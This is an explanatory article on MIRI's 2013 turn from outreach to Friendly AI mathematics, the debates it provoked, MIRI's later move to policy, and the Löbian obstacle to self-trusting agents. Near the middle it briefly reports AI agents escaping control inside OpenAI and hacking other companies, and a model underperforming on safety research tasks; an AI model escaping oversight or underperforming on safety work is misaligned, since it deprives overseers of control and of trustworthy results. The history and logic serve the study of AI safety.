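# MIRI's 2013 turn from outreach to Friendly AI mathematics

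## What did the Singularity Institute change in 2012 and 2013?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, concerned with the danger that AI smarter than people could pose to humanity. Until January 2013 it was called the Singularity Institute, and its largest public activity was the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on future technology. Between spring 2012 and April 2013 the institute handed its courses in clear thinking to a new organisation, sold the conference and made mathematical research its main work. Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in November 2011, led these changes.

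### The institute before 2012

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded the institute in July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the history on MIRI's website, the founders at first wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Over the next three years, Yudkowsky came to think that such a system would not share human values unless someone worked out how to make it do so, and the institute turned to that problem.

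The Singularity Institute worried that an AI able to redesign itself could raise its own intelligence, use the gain to redesign itself again, and end up far beyond human ability, a process known as an intelligence explosion. Such an AI could be dangerous without hating anyone. The institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) told supporters that it might displace civilisation as a side effect of using up resources that people need to live, such as carbon, oxygen or physical space. The institute called its remedy "Friendly AI", meaning a stably self-improving AI with humane values. In *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, the transcript of an October 2013 meeting that the funder Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky described each self-modification as a potentially critical failure, because one error could permanently warp the system. The AI therefore has to keep its good goals through every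 rewrite, not just start with them.

The institute did little outreach in its first years. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reports that Yudkowsky wrote design documents for a superhuman AI and that the institute started a programming language, Flare, which it cancelled in 2003. Outreach became the main focus later. The institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 and held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University in May 2006. Yudkowsky then spent several years writing the Sequences, a long series of blog posts about human reasoning, and used them to start the community website LessWrong in 2009. Muehlhauser wrote in December 2012 that the institute had "largely focused on movement-building" for twelve years, which describes the second half of that period much better than the first.

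By 2011 the institute was doing research, running the Summit and teaching rationality. The Summit drew about 1,000 people a year and had begun to make a profit. The rationality training was new, and consisted of a one-week "minicamp" and a longer "boot camp" in the summer of 2011, which taught people to recognise and correct common errors of judgement. The institute's worry about AI gave it a reason to offer this training, because Yudkowsky had found over the years that people struggled to think clearly about the risk and often dismissed it. Anna Salamon, who had worked at the institute since 2008, volunteered to look for a way round that problem.

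The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), published that August under then president Michael Vassar, already included some of the later changes. It listed solving open problems in Friendly AI theory first among its three core strategies, ahead of attracting people and money and improving the organisation. It also proposed moving rationality training elsewhere so that the institute could concentrate on Friendly AI. But it called for keeping the Summit, which the institute later stopped running, and expanding it with corporate sponsors and perhaps editions abroad. The Summit was one of four priorities for 2011–2012, and another was outreach, education and fundraising.

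The organisation behind the plan was weak. Two former employees had stolen $118,803 in 2009. Muehlhauser, who arrived as an intern in April 2011, wrote in *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* (2012) that the institute had been "in pretty bad shape" at the time, with "an incredible number of holes" to climb out of.

### Karnofsky's critique

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the best-known outside assessment of the institute, was half about those weaknesses and half about three objections to the idea of Friendly AI. Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published it on LessWrong on 11 May 2012 to explain why GiveWell did not recommend giving to the institute.

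Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built a superintelligent AI and had a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. Even then, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. The formal definition of safety might be wrong, the values themselves might be catastrophic in some unforeseen way, or the AI might have a faulty model of the world. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and this one would depend entirely on a theory that no one had been able to test.

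Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a "tool". Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car. An "agent", by contrast, works out the best action and then carries it out. Karnofsky argued that a very intelligent tool could be extremely useful with much less danger, and could even help people think through the Friendliness problem, which might make all earlier theory on it obsolete. His third objection was to the institute's forecast, which depended on a sudden jump to general intelligence. He thought that specialised AI could well transform the world first, beyond anything a theorist in 2012 could prepare for. He put the probability at over 90% that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

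Karnofsky found that the institute had few achievements or impressive endorsements and had offered no clear measures by which others could judge it. He also thought its staff and supporters believed, without good reason, that they were more rational than other people. He argued that donors who cared about the cause would do better to hold their money back for the time being.

Muehlhauser had read a draft and largely conceded the organisational points. He thought the remaining objections were mistaken, but admitted that the institute had never written clear answers to them. In the comments under Karnofsky's post, he added that when he became executive director and phoned the institute's advisers, most said that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice.

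There is little evidence that the 2013 turn was a response to this critique. Muehlhauser wrote in the summer of 2012 that moving from movement-building to Friendly AI research was "a shift I have been fighting for since I was made Executive Director", which puts the start of the effort six months before Karnofsky's post. Donors were pressing for the same thing. Karnofsky's three objections were all reasons to doubt the value of Friendliness theory, so they gave little reason to do more of it. The complaints about competence and the lack of outside checks may well have had more influence, since Muehlhauser already agreed with much of that.

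### The training, the Summit and the name

The institute's first change was to move rationality training into a separate organisation. In May 2012 it announced a permanent name for its training group, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). The four founders were Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch. By July CFAR had charitable status and its own website, and the institute promised in that month's newsletter to spin it off later that year. By December CFAR was independent and about to run its own fundraiser. Muehlhauser considered the launch perhaps the most impressive thing the institute had done all year, and the main reason it had fallen behind on other goals.

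The idea of selling the Summit came from Singularity University, which taught students and business leaders about fast-moving technologies and offered to buy the conference. In early 2014, Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that the institute entered negotiations in mid-2012 and provisionally decided then to reduce its outreach. The decision depended on the sale, and the institute would have kept running the Summit if the sale had fallen through.

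Supporters could not have known this at the time. The July newsletter still described the institute's future as "Singularity research and outreach", advertised the October Summit and invited applications for a communications director. This is unsurprising, since the institute had not yet closed a deal, but it also means the cut in outreach was much less settled in 2012 than it looks in hindsight.

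Singularity University (2012) announced the purchase on 6 December. It acquired the conference, the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org, and the institute agreed to find another name and help produce some later Summits. Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", which could not be spent on the institute's daily running costs. The money came in over time, and in mid-2015 MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* described the payments as recently concluded. In the press release, Muehlhauser said the institute was looking to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. He announced "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research" to donors and promised that a much larger share of the funds raised in 2013 would go to research. Singularity University had not scheduled another Summit by early 2014.

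The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. The sale had required it to change its name, to prevent confusion with Singularity University. In the announcement, MIRI said it had done market research in which researchers in particular said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". They also pointed out that a general name is safer because an organisation's work may change. MIRI's models were bodies such as the Santa Fe Institute and the Stanford AI Laboratory. The new name was easy to spell and pronounce, and it suited the move towards technical research. MIRI's stated mission was still to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society.

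The staff also changed. According to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Amy Willey, the chief operating officer and organiser of the last three Summits, left at the end of 2012, partly because of the sale and partly because she had moved to Michigan. Michael Anissimov, the media director, left in January, which MIRI's *March Newsletter* attributed to the sale and "major changes" in the public communications strategy. In April the institute also stopped employing a full-time executive assistant, whom it no longer needed for its more technical work.

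### "MIRI's Strategy for 2013"

From January to March 2013 the staff spent dozens of hours on planning and consulted more than 20 outside advisers. On 11 April they celebrated a "relaunch" as a mathematics research institute with a party in San Francisco, and on 13 April they published the resulting plan as a blog post, *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*.

The institute had already stopped running rationality training and the Summit when the April post appeared, and the post lists both among the changes of the past year. In the post, the institute also announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and shift its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI. Short accounts tend to merge these changes into one. MIRI's *Assessing our past and potential impact* (2015), for example, describes a single pivot from movement growth, through Summits and writings on rationality, to an organisation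 that "focuses solely on novel technical research".

The first decision was not entirely new. In a later review, Muehlhauser called it largely a continuation of the provisional decision of mid-2012, which the sale had made final. The April post mainly added the second decision, about the kind of research. In December the institute had promised donors more research without saying how much of it would be mathematics, but the fund for a Friendly AI team, the search for mathematicians and a small mathematical workshop in November all suggested a move in that direction.

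The post explains the choice by dividing MIRI's past research into three kinds. Expository research organises and explains ideas that a few specialists already know but that are scattered across conversations and mailing-list archives. Strategic research is about how technologies will develop and which interventions available today would do the most good. Friendly AI research is about how to build a safe AI system.

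Friendly AI research in turn contains "philosophy problems", which are still too confusing for anyone to state crisply, and "math problems", which a mathematician could start on from the statement alone. The post's example of a philosophy problem is the extrapolation of human values, which roughly means working out what people would want if they understood more. Its example of a math problem is the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty from mathematical logic in which an AI that acts only on what it can prove seems able to trust only successors that reason in a weaker system than its own.

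MIRI hoped to eventually turn all the philosophy problems into math problems. It cited as precedents Claude Shannon's formalization of information in 1948, Andrey Kolmogorov's of complexity in 1965, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's of rational choice in the 1940s. These are real successes, but a list of successes doesn't show how often the method fails on confusing questions. Whether human values could be formalized in the same way was the sort of thing Karnofsky had doubted.

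The division also determined the plan for the year. MIRI would invest little in new expository work. Strategic research would take a nontrivial minority of the research budget. Carl Shulman, a staff researcher, was to spend nearly all of 2013 on it, and Yudkowsky had just spent most of January to March on it. Philosophy problems also ranked behind mathematics. MIRI therefore decided in April 2013 to change the proportions of its work, and the 2015 description of this as a turn to "solely" technical research overstates the change.

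The post also says, somewhat generously, that the institute had "largely accomplished" the short-term goals of the 2011 plan. Muehlhauser's own goal-by-goal review in the summer of 2012 shows which goals those were: a new website, better records of donors, more volunteers, an active LessWrong, and more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all earlier years together. Under the goal of using researchers to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory, he wrote that he had never planned to be doing this by the end of 2012. MIRI now planned to begin that work in earnest, but cautiously, with several small workshops at about $5,000 each and some visiting fellowships. Yudkowsky was to write up open problems for mathematicians to work on. Muehlhauser had been looking to hire new research staff in December, but now MIRI might hire them later, once it had better evidence about how to produce such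 mathematics efficiently.

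## Why did MIRI put mathematics ahead of outreach, and did it keep to that?

MIRI's published case for mathematics was mostly about what a small nonprofit could get done. It gave little argument that the results would make AI safer, and several objections raised in 2013 were about that gap. MIRI prioritized theory until 2017, then moved to research with more engineering. Since 2024 it has put policy and public communication ahead of both kinds of research.

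### The April 2013 argument

MIRI granted that its outreach had brought its mission to thousands of people, but doubted that more of it would add much. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford, had also recently done more to publicise the problem. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge was starting to do so, and had already attracted press coverage in November 2012. MIRI could not match the prestige of either university.

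MIRI then had to choose a kind of research. It thought its introductory papers had been very useful, but Bostrom was writing a book that would cover many of the same topics. Good strategic research was also valuable, but it was hard to buy because very few people knew enough to contribute. Newcomers struggled to catch up because the experts had not written down most of their analysis. MIRI thought good philosophical work on Friendly AI was just as hard to buy.

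Mathematics looked more promising. Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side of Friendly AI theory, and MIRI's workshops were making it a hub for others interested in the subject. A well-defined problem can also attract people who do not share MIRI's worries, whereas strategic research on AI rests on assumptions that many academics reject. MIRI cited Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist who commented on a draft about probability and logic within hours of it appearing on MIRI's blog.

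The example is evidence that good mathematicians would look at this work. But a blog comment takes a few minutes, and MIRI needed people who would work on a problem for months.

### Yudkowsky's reasons and Muehlhauser's

MIRI's two leaders explained their different reasons for the change at a meeting on 27 October 2013. Karnofsky had called the meeting because he and two friends, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, kept telling each other that MIRI's strategy was bad. Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there.

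In the transcript that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky explained that civilisation was not dealing with the problem and he did not expect it to start, "so our mission: just go do it". He wanted to gather people who could solve all the theoretical problems between the present and a Friendly AI, and to find the money to pay them. He had never had much hope of approaching an AI project 30 years later and giving it results that would make its system safe, because he thought the project would need to have worked with safety in mind from the beginning.

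Muehlhauser agreed that nobody else would make the technical progress, but most of his reasons were about other benefits. He expected technical problems to attract cleverer people than strategic research could, and he wanted those people to think about strategy once they arrived. He was already bringing workshop participants into a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's book. His model for this was Paul Christiano, a young computer scientist who first became interested because he liked the puzzle of using cryptography to confine an AI. Christiano became a good strategist after more than 200 hours of conversation with Shulman.

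He also believed that people would learn some strategic facts only by trying to build a Friendly AI. One was how many designs close to a Friendly AI would be worse than an AI with no interest in people. Finally, technical work got more attention from academics, and other organisations, such as CFAR and FHI, were now doing much of what MIRI used to do.

Muehlhauser doubted that MIRI would build most of a Friendly AI itself, and recruits or academic standing would be worth having even if no theorem was used in a working system. Yudkowsky's reason for the decision depended much more on the research succeeding.

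### Wei Dai on strategy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, challenged the claim about strategic insight. In an online exchange in 2013, he asked Muehlhauser what MIRI had learned about strategy from its workshops. "Very little so far; we haven't been doing this for long," Muehlhauser answered. That was a fair answer after a few months, but Dai thought mathematics was a very inefficient way to learn strategy.

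Dai also thought the research might do harm. Progress on Friendly AI could help people who wanted to build AI without making it safe, and mathematicians who came for the puzzles might move on to making AI more capable. He asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it later decided this was happening. Muehlhauser said MIRI was keeping to research it considered safe to publish, and asked whether Dai wouldn't prefer an AI with more safety work behind it to one with less. Dai was not sure, because an almost-Friendly AI could be worse than an indifferent one. Muehlhauser agreed that this needed more analysis.

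Dai's other complaint was that MIRI made almost no effort to interest people in strategy. Muehlhauser said this was wrong, since MIRI had paid Shulman for years to do mostly that, and most of its publications were about strategy. Dai also called it crazy that Yudkowsky and Shulman had known many of the important arguments for five years or more without writing them down, and Muehlhauser did not disagree. Muehlhauser had tried paying people to interview the two and write up notes, but this mostly failed unless he did the writing himself.

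Dai concluded that outsiders should build on whatever was public, and that MIRI was wrongly discouraging them by telling them how much they had to catch up on. As evidence he cited his own posts on strategy, which he had found fairly easy to write and which readers had liked. Muehlhauser replied that insiders had probably already considered most of the ideas in those posts. That may have been true, but Dai's point was that nobody outside could check it.

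He also found the weakest step in the April argument. Academics may well take up mathematics more readily than strategy, but that is a reason to prefer mathematics only if their interest in it would do about as much good as their interest in strategy. Muehlhauser left this disagreement for a meeting in person.

### Who should do the work, and when

At the October meeting, Steinhardt said he was not sure mathematicians had the best skills for the problem. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with people in AI and less with whichever academics happened to pay attention. He thought the problem was too big for a team that Yudkowsky had picked and trained, and that it needed a field on the scale of string theory.

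Much of the disagreement was about how to hand a problem over to other researchers. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a description in plain English was enough, because academics know how to formalize a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky would not count on that. According to MIRI's January 2014 summary of the meeting, he thought MIRI had to get a problem 50% or 80% solved before anyone else could take it on. Steinhardt conceded that Yudkowsky's approach would get more people to engage. But his approach does not remove the doubt about skills, because a problem in finished mathematical form will mostly attract people who like mathematics.

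Steinhardt also questioned whether designers had to build safety in from the start. He described a sliding scale, on which more technical work on safety lets people add it later in development. Building it in from the start takes the least technical work but much more outreach, because somebody has to persuade the builders to do it. If so, Yudkowsky's insistence on safety from the ground up was a reason to do more outreach.

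Yudkowsky replied that it depended on the part. He was happy to put a vision system trained by statistical methods inside a Friendly AI, but much gloomier about taking a whole system developed without these constraints and adding Friendliness afterwards. Testing would not reassure him, because a superintelligence would act in conditions that no test had sampled. Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could be very robust and logical methods were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. He was right about how people would build AI. MIRI itself says on its 2026 campaign site, *Do not accept*, that developers grow and train AI and cannot simply program it to think in a particular way. Whether anyone can make such systems safe afterwards is still an open question.

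Karnofsky and Amodei also thought it fairly easy to get people to rally behind a safety problem. Amodei noted that NASA takes asteroids seriously, and believed that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had for a time declined to fund synthetic biology because of the danger. Yudkowsky ranked dangers by how hard they are to understand, from asteroids through global warming, biotechnology and nanotechnology to AI, and thought that governments stopped understanding them somewhere between biotechnology and nanotechnology. He saw a precedent in the Foresight Institute, which had tried to engage academics on nanotechnology and, in his view, failed.

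Karnofsky proposed waiting instead for the kind of AI tools he had described in 2012. He thought people had almost no chance of building a Friendly AI without them. The philosophical problems would remain, but researchers could then experiment on an actual AI, whereas in 2013 they had only theory. Yudkowsky answered that AI development might go too fast for anyone to use the better tools in time, and that an AI helpful enough for the job might not be safe.

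Those tools now exist for mathematics. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026) that in November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Karnofsky's advice was therefore good for anyone who wanted only theorems from MIRI's programme.

But the Riemann hypothesis had an exact statement long before it had a proof, and a computer can check the proof. Nobody has an equally exact statement of what it means for an AI not to manipulate its supervisors. Participants in the October meeting discussed that question at length without settling it. An AI's success with theorems doesn't show that it can find the right statement, or that people could trust the one it found. Two weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had reported in *AI #194* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research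 tasks.

The timing was also close to what Yudkowsky had feared. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents escaped control inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July.

### Outreach after the cut

MIRI did cut outreach in 2013, and Muehlhauser reviewed the results in January 2014. He distinguished direct outreach, which presents the case about superintelligent AI to the public, from indirect outreach, which spreads ideas that prepare people for it. These ideas include rationality and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

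He could find little effect from direct outreach. The new website had 28,613 visitors a month, about twice as many as the old one, but the newsletter gained fewer than 900 subscribers and ended the year with 10,024. By his recollection, talks at six places reached about 195 people in total, compared with roughly 1,000 at a single Summit. The talks at a conference for effective altruists led to some donations, but he had no specific evidence that the other talks did more than keep MIRI in touch with its existing supporters. He thought speaking about AI at networking events had achieved almost nothing. MIRI also invited major journalists to two events but got no major stories.

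Indirect outreach did better, above all *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long fan fiction in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. MIRI kept Yudkowsky on salary while he wrote new chapters, and distributed more than 2,500 paperback copies of the first 17 chapters. When people donated, did research or helped MIRI in some other way, Muehlhauser usually asked how they had first come across it. The most common answer was now the Harry Potter story, followed by the Sequences.

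This evidence is informal. Muehlhauser gave no counts, and he asked only people who had already turned up, so he could not tell how many readers had enjoyed the story and done nothing more. He warned that data MIRI was still gathering might overturn his conclusions. Still, his explanation is plausible. Talks about AI had attracted people interested in future technology, while the story attracted people who wanted to reason better, who were more likely to act on MIRI's arguments.

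For 2014, MIRI planned to do even less direct outreach and to give Yudkowsky more time for the story. Giving him that time fit poorly with the April argument, in which Yudkowsky was MIRI's main advantage in Friendly AI theory.

### The return to the public

In December 2020 Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director, wrote that the research that replaced theory as MIRI's main effort in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

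Yudkowsky resumed public outreach before MIRI had a new strategy. In early 2023 he published an article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, and followed it with a TED talk. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House press briefing. In early 2024 Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably come ahead of research. MIRI's main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

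Bourgon explained that MIRI had lost hope of a technical solution in time and had gained a little hope that people would listen. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, and the public and policymakers had reacted more sensibly to talk of extinction than MIRI had predicted. In 2023, Bourgon had attended a US Senate forum that opened with a question about how likely each participant thought doomsday was. He still thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to work. One staff member disagreed, arguing much as MIRI had in April 2013 that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage.

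In *robo's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous LessWrong user robo was harsher about the decade before, writing that people who feared AI had wanted to stop others from building it but had responded by researching how to build it, when they could have asked governments to make it illegal. The criticism fits the April 2013 post, which doesn't discuss asking governments for anything. By autumn 2026 MIRI could point to AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees calling for a possible slowdown, so Karnofsky and Amodei seem to have judged people's willingness to rally better than Yudkowsky did. But these calls came after chatbots had shown the public what AI could do, so they are weak evidence of how a government would have answered MIRI in 2013.

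MIRI's best-known recent work is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller that Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. That December, MIRI (2025) wrote that members of Congress had said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking, but that it did not yet know how much action would follow. MIRI had about seven people working full-time on communications. In late 2025, its Technical Governance Team compared four ways of governing AI, found that only a global halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, and drafted a sample treaty.

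In 2026 MIRI started a daily news service about AI. According to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), the service covers subjects such as jobs and privacy as well as extinction, because MIRI hopes this will make new readers more willing to consider the larger danger. This resembles the indirect outreach that Muehlhauser favoured.

In November 2026, MIRI launched an advertising campaign, a very direct form of outreach, with a film intended for cinemas and outdoor advertising planned for New York. In *rcc's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user called rcc complained that the film does not define superintelligence or explain why it would threaten anyone. Muehlhauser had the same difficulty in 2013, when he found that strangers needed too many steps explained before they could follow the argument. Another user replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies, so there may be fewer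 steps to explain now.

MIRI has therefore given up its 2013 premises that more public outreach was of doubtful value and that universities were better placed to do it. It also no longer accepts Yudkowsky's view that governments could not understand the danger. Its advantage in Friendly AI theory no longer decides what it does, because it doesn't expect technical alignment research to succeed in time. It still does some of that research, but ranks it below policy, communications and technical governance.

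## What is the Löbian obstacle, and how far did the 2013 work get past it?

The Löbian obstacle is the apparent inability of a proof-based AI to trust a successor that reasons in a system as strong as its own. It arises because no consistent system of logic that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove that all its own theorems are true. In 2013 MIRI's researchers found several ways around the obstacle for idealised agents that reason by proof, but each had a drawback, and none extended to agents that have to weigh probabilities.

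The main account is *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), which MIRI released as a draft in June and revised in October. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wrote the paper and did the original research, which they refined with others at two MIRI workshops. "Tiling" agents can approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, which can do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

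### A parent, a child and two registers

In the paper's example, an agent can write numbers into two registers. It earns 20 dollars if the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12, and nothing if it leaves the registers alone. Any other pair costs it 1,000 dollars. An agent that acts only on proof can earn the 20 dollars, because it can prove that 2 and 6 are a winning pair before it writes anything.

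Suppose this agent, the parent, considers building a child to set the registers instead. The child will follow the same rule and act only once it has proved that its action wins. If the parent can predict that the child will write 2 and 6, it can check those numbers and approve. But the main reason to build a successor is that it may be cleverer, and then the parent can't predict its actions in detail and needs a general argument that covers whatever it might do. MIRI later called reasoning about such a successor "Vingean reflection".

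Let T be the proof system that both agents use, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules from which they derive theorems. The parent would like to argue as follows:

1. The child's code lets it take an action only after it finds a proof in T that the action wins.
2. So if the child takes an action, T proves that the action wins.
3. So the action does win.

The parent can establish the first two steps by reading the child's code. To reach the third, it has to infer that a sentence is true from the fact that T proves it, for any sentence the child might prove. The soundness schema for T is the collection of statements of the form "if T proves this sentence, then it is true", one for each sentence.

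The problem arises because the parent reasons inside T, and T cannot prove its own soundness schema. This seems odd given the designers' own view of T. In an interview by Muehlhauser (2013), *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein, a researcher at Bristol University who had attended two of the workshops, pointed out that the designers themselves trust proofs in T, or they would have given the AI another system.

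### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It holds for any system T that contains enough arithmetic, including Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. If T proves "if S is provable in T, then S" for some statement S, then T already proves S.

For example, S could be "3 and 5 are a winning pair", which is false because their product is 15. If T proved "if T proves that 3 and 5 win, then they win", it would also prove that 3 and 5 win, and the parent would lose 1,000 dollars. A system that proved its whole soundness schema would likewise prove every sentence, true or false.

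The proof is short. Write □S for "T proves S", and suppose that T proves □S → S. Kurt Gödel's method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves gives a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to "if L is provable, then S", or □L → S. The following reasoning takes place inside T:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then □L → S is provable too, because it is equivalent to L.
2. If L is provable, □L is also provable, because T can check a proof mechanically.
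3. Together these give a proof of S. So □L → □S.
4. By assumption □S → S, so □L → S.
5. But □L → S is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L. It can therefore prove □L, and step 4 then gives S.

Fallenstein's *Naturalistic trust among AIs* (2013) explains the result with a parable. A mathematician proves a theorem by relying on the fact that her thesis advisor proved it. The advisor relied on her own advisor, and so on without end, so infinitely many people have "proved" a theorem that nobody ever worked out. Fallenstein explains that this cannot happen in a sound system, because each mathematician can rely only on an advisor who used a weaker system, and the sequence of weaker systems must end.

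The same thing happens to the agents. Let PA+1 be PA together with the soundness schema for PA, let PA+2 add the soundness schema for PA+1, and so on. A parent that reasons in PA+3 can complete its argument about a child that reasons in PA+2. The child can approve a grandchild that reasons in PA+1, and the grandchild can approve an agent that reasons in PA. That last agent cannot approve a copy of itself. Starting from PA+1,000 makes the chain longer, but it still ends, which is a serious defect in an AI that is supposed to rewrite itself billions of times.

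### Herreshoff's infinite descent

Herreshoff's way round the obstacle is to let the chain of systems run downwards for ever. The obvious attempt is to define a sequence T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each system consists of PA and the soundness schema for the next. Unfortunately, an argument much like Löb's shows that all of these systems are inconsistent. Herreshoff therefore made the trust conditional:

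Tₙ = PA + "if ψ(n), then (if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ)", for every sentence φ

Here ψ(n) means that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Logicians can encode any proof as a number, so a computer can check whether ψ(n) holds. An agent using T₇ checks that 7 does not encode such a proof and concludes that everything T₈ proves is true. It can then approve a child that uses T₈ to set the registers. In the same way, that child can approve its own child, which uses T₉.

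The definition looks circular because each system refers to the next and there is no last one. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* (2013) presents a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that the simpler, unconditional definition picks out exactly one sequence of theories.

The conditional systems are consistent as long as ZFC is, as the argument for T₀ shows. If ZFC contains a contradiction, some number n encodes it, the condition fails at n, and Tₙ adds nothing to PA. Counting back from n to 0 then gives the finite chain PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on, which is consistent. So ZFC can prove "if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent". If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could verify that and, by the result above, prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed only an inconsistent system can do.

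The drawback is that these systems prove something false. They can reproduce the argument that unconditional trust leads to a contradiction, so they prove that the condition fails at some number. An agent using T₀ therefore concludes that set theory contains a contradiction, but it never finds one because the condition holds at every number it checks.

Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox*, a brief report from MIRI's December 2013 workshop, showed that a cleverer condition would not remove this drawback. In its example, each agent in a line wants somebody to press a button at some point, and may leave the job to its successor if it can prove that somebody will press the button. The first agent reasons that its successor will either press the button or have a proof that somebody later will. It trusts such proofs, so it leaves the button alone. Every later agent reasons in the same way,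 and nobody presses the button. Each agent has proved a false statement, so their proof systems cannot all have been sound. The result covers any infinite sequence of theories in which each proves the full soundness of the next, provided that arithmetic can describe the sequence.

Agents can avoid the falsehood by trusting their successors less. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, described a sequence that she had worked out with Christiano:

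Tₙ = PA + "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent"

All of these systems are sound. Consistency is weaker than soundness, but it is enough for goals that a single observable failure would refute. If a successor wrongly proved that the world would never be destroyed, the world would be destroyed at some particular moment. If a computer can simulate the world, basic arithmetic could verify that the destruction happened then, and the successor's system would contradict itself. The register goal also qualifies, because a finite calculation settles whether a pair wins, but the goal of having somebody eventually press the button does not.

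Each system in Fallenstein's sequence is still stronger than the next, because it proves the next system consistent, which that system cannot prove about itself. But strength declines less than in the chain that ends at PA. The proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a system's strength, can fall only finitely many times, so from some point on all the successors have the same ordinal.

Logicians are still working out how much each system in an infinite sequence can prove about the reliability of the next. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) starts from the known result that no program can list an infinite sequence of sufficiently strong systems in which each is "2-consistent" and proves that the next one is too. 2-consistency rules out some false theorems as well as contradictions. Łełyk and Walsh ask what happens when the sequence is too complex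 for a program to list. An AI could not use such a sequence, so the known result matters more for MIRI's purpose.

### Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein's other solution keeps every agent in the same proof system. It adds a symbol κ to PA, which stands for a whole number that nobody specifies, and a rule for using proofs that mention it. In a simple version, the rule for every statement φ is:

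If κ is greater than 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)

Agents now act on a proof that nothing will go wrong for κ steps. Suppose the parent spends one step building a child. It knows that the child will act only on a proof that nobody will write a losing pair in the κ steps after that. By the rule, the parent may conclude this for the first κ − 1 of those steps. It can check directly that nothing goes wrong while it builds the child, which completes the κ steps its proof must cover. The child can approve a grandchild by the same argument, with the same system and the same standard.

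The rule is sound for every value of κ. If κ is 0, the rule has no effect, and everything T proves is true for κ = 0. If κ is 1, the rule only yields statements about 0, which are true by the first case. The case of 2 follows from the case of 1 in the same way, and so on. Agents that use this rule, unlike Herreshoff's, do not have to believe anything false.

Someone outside the system can see that the proof works for every κ, so nothing will ever go wrong, but the agent cannot turn its result about κ into a result about all numbers. It cannot even prove that κ is greater than 0, because that would let it prove its own system consistent. An agent may therefore approve an endless line of successors on a guarantee that, as far as it can prove, covers no time at all. The method also needs a goal, such as avoiding harm, that the agent can divide into steps.

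The tiling paper presented polymorphism as a way to tile without losing mathematical strength. In December, MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) included Fallenstein's note *Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism*. So at least one way of making the idea precise does lose strength.

### Weaver's response

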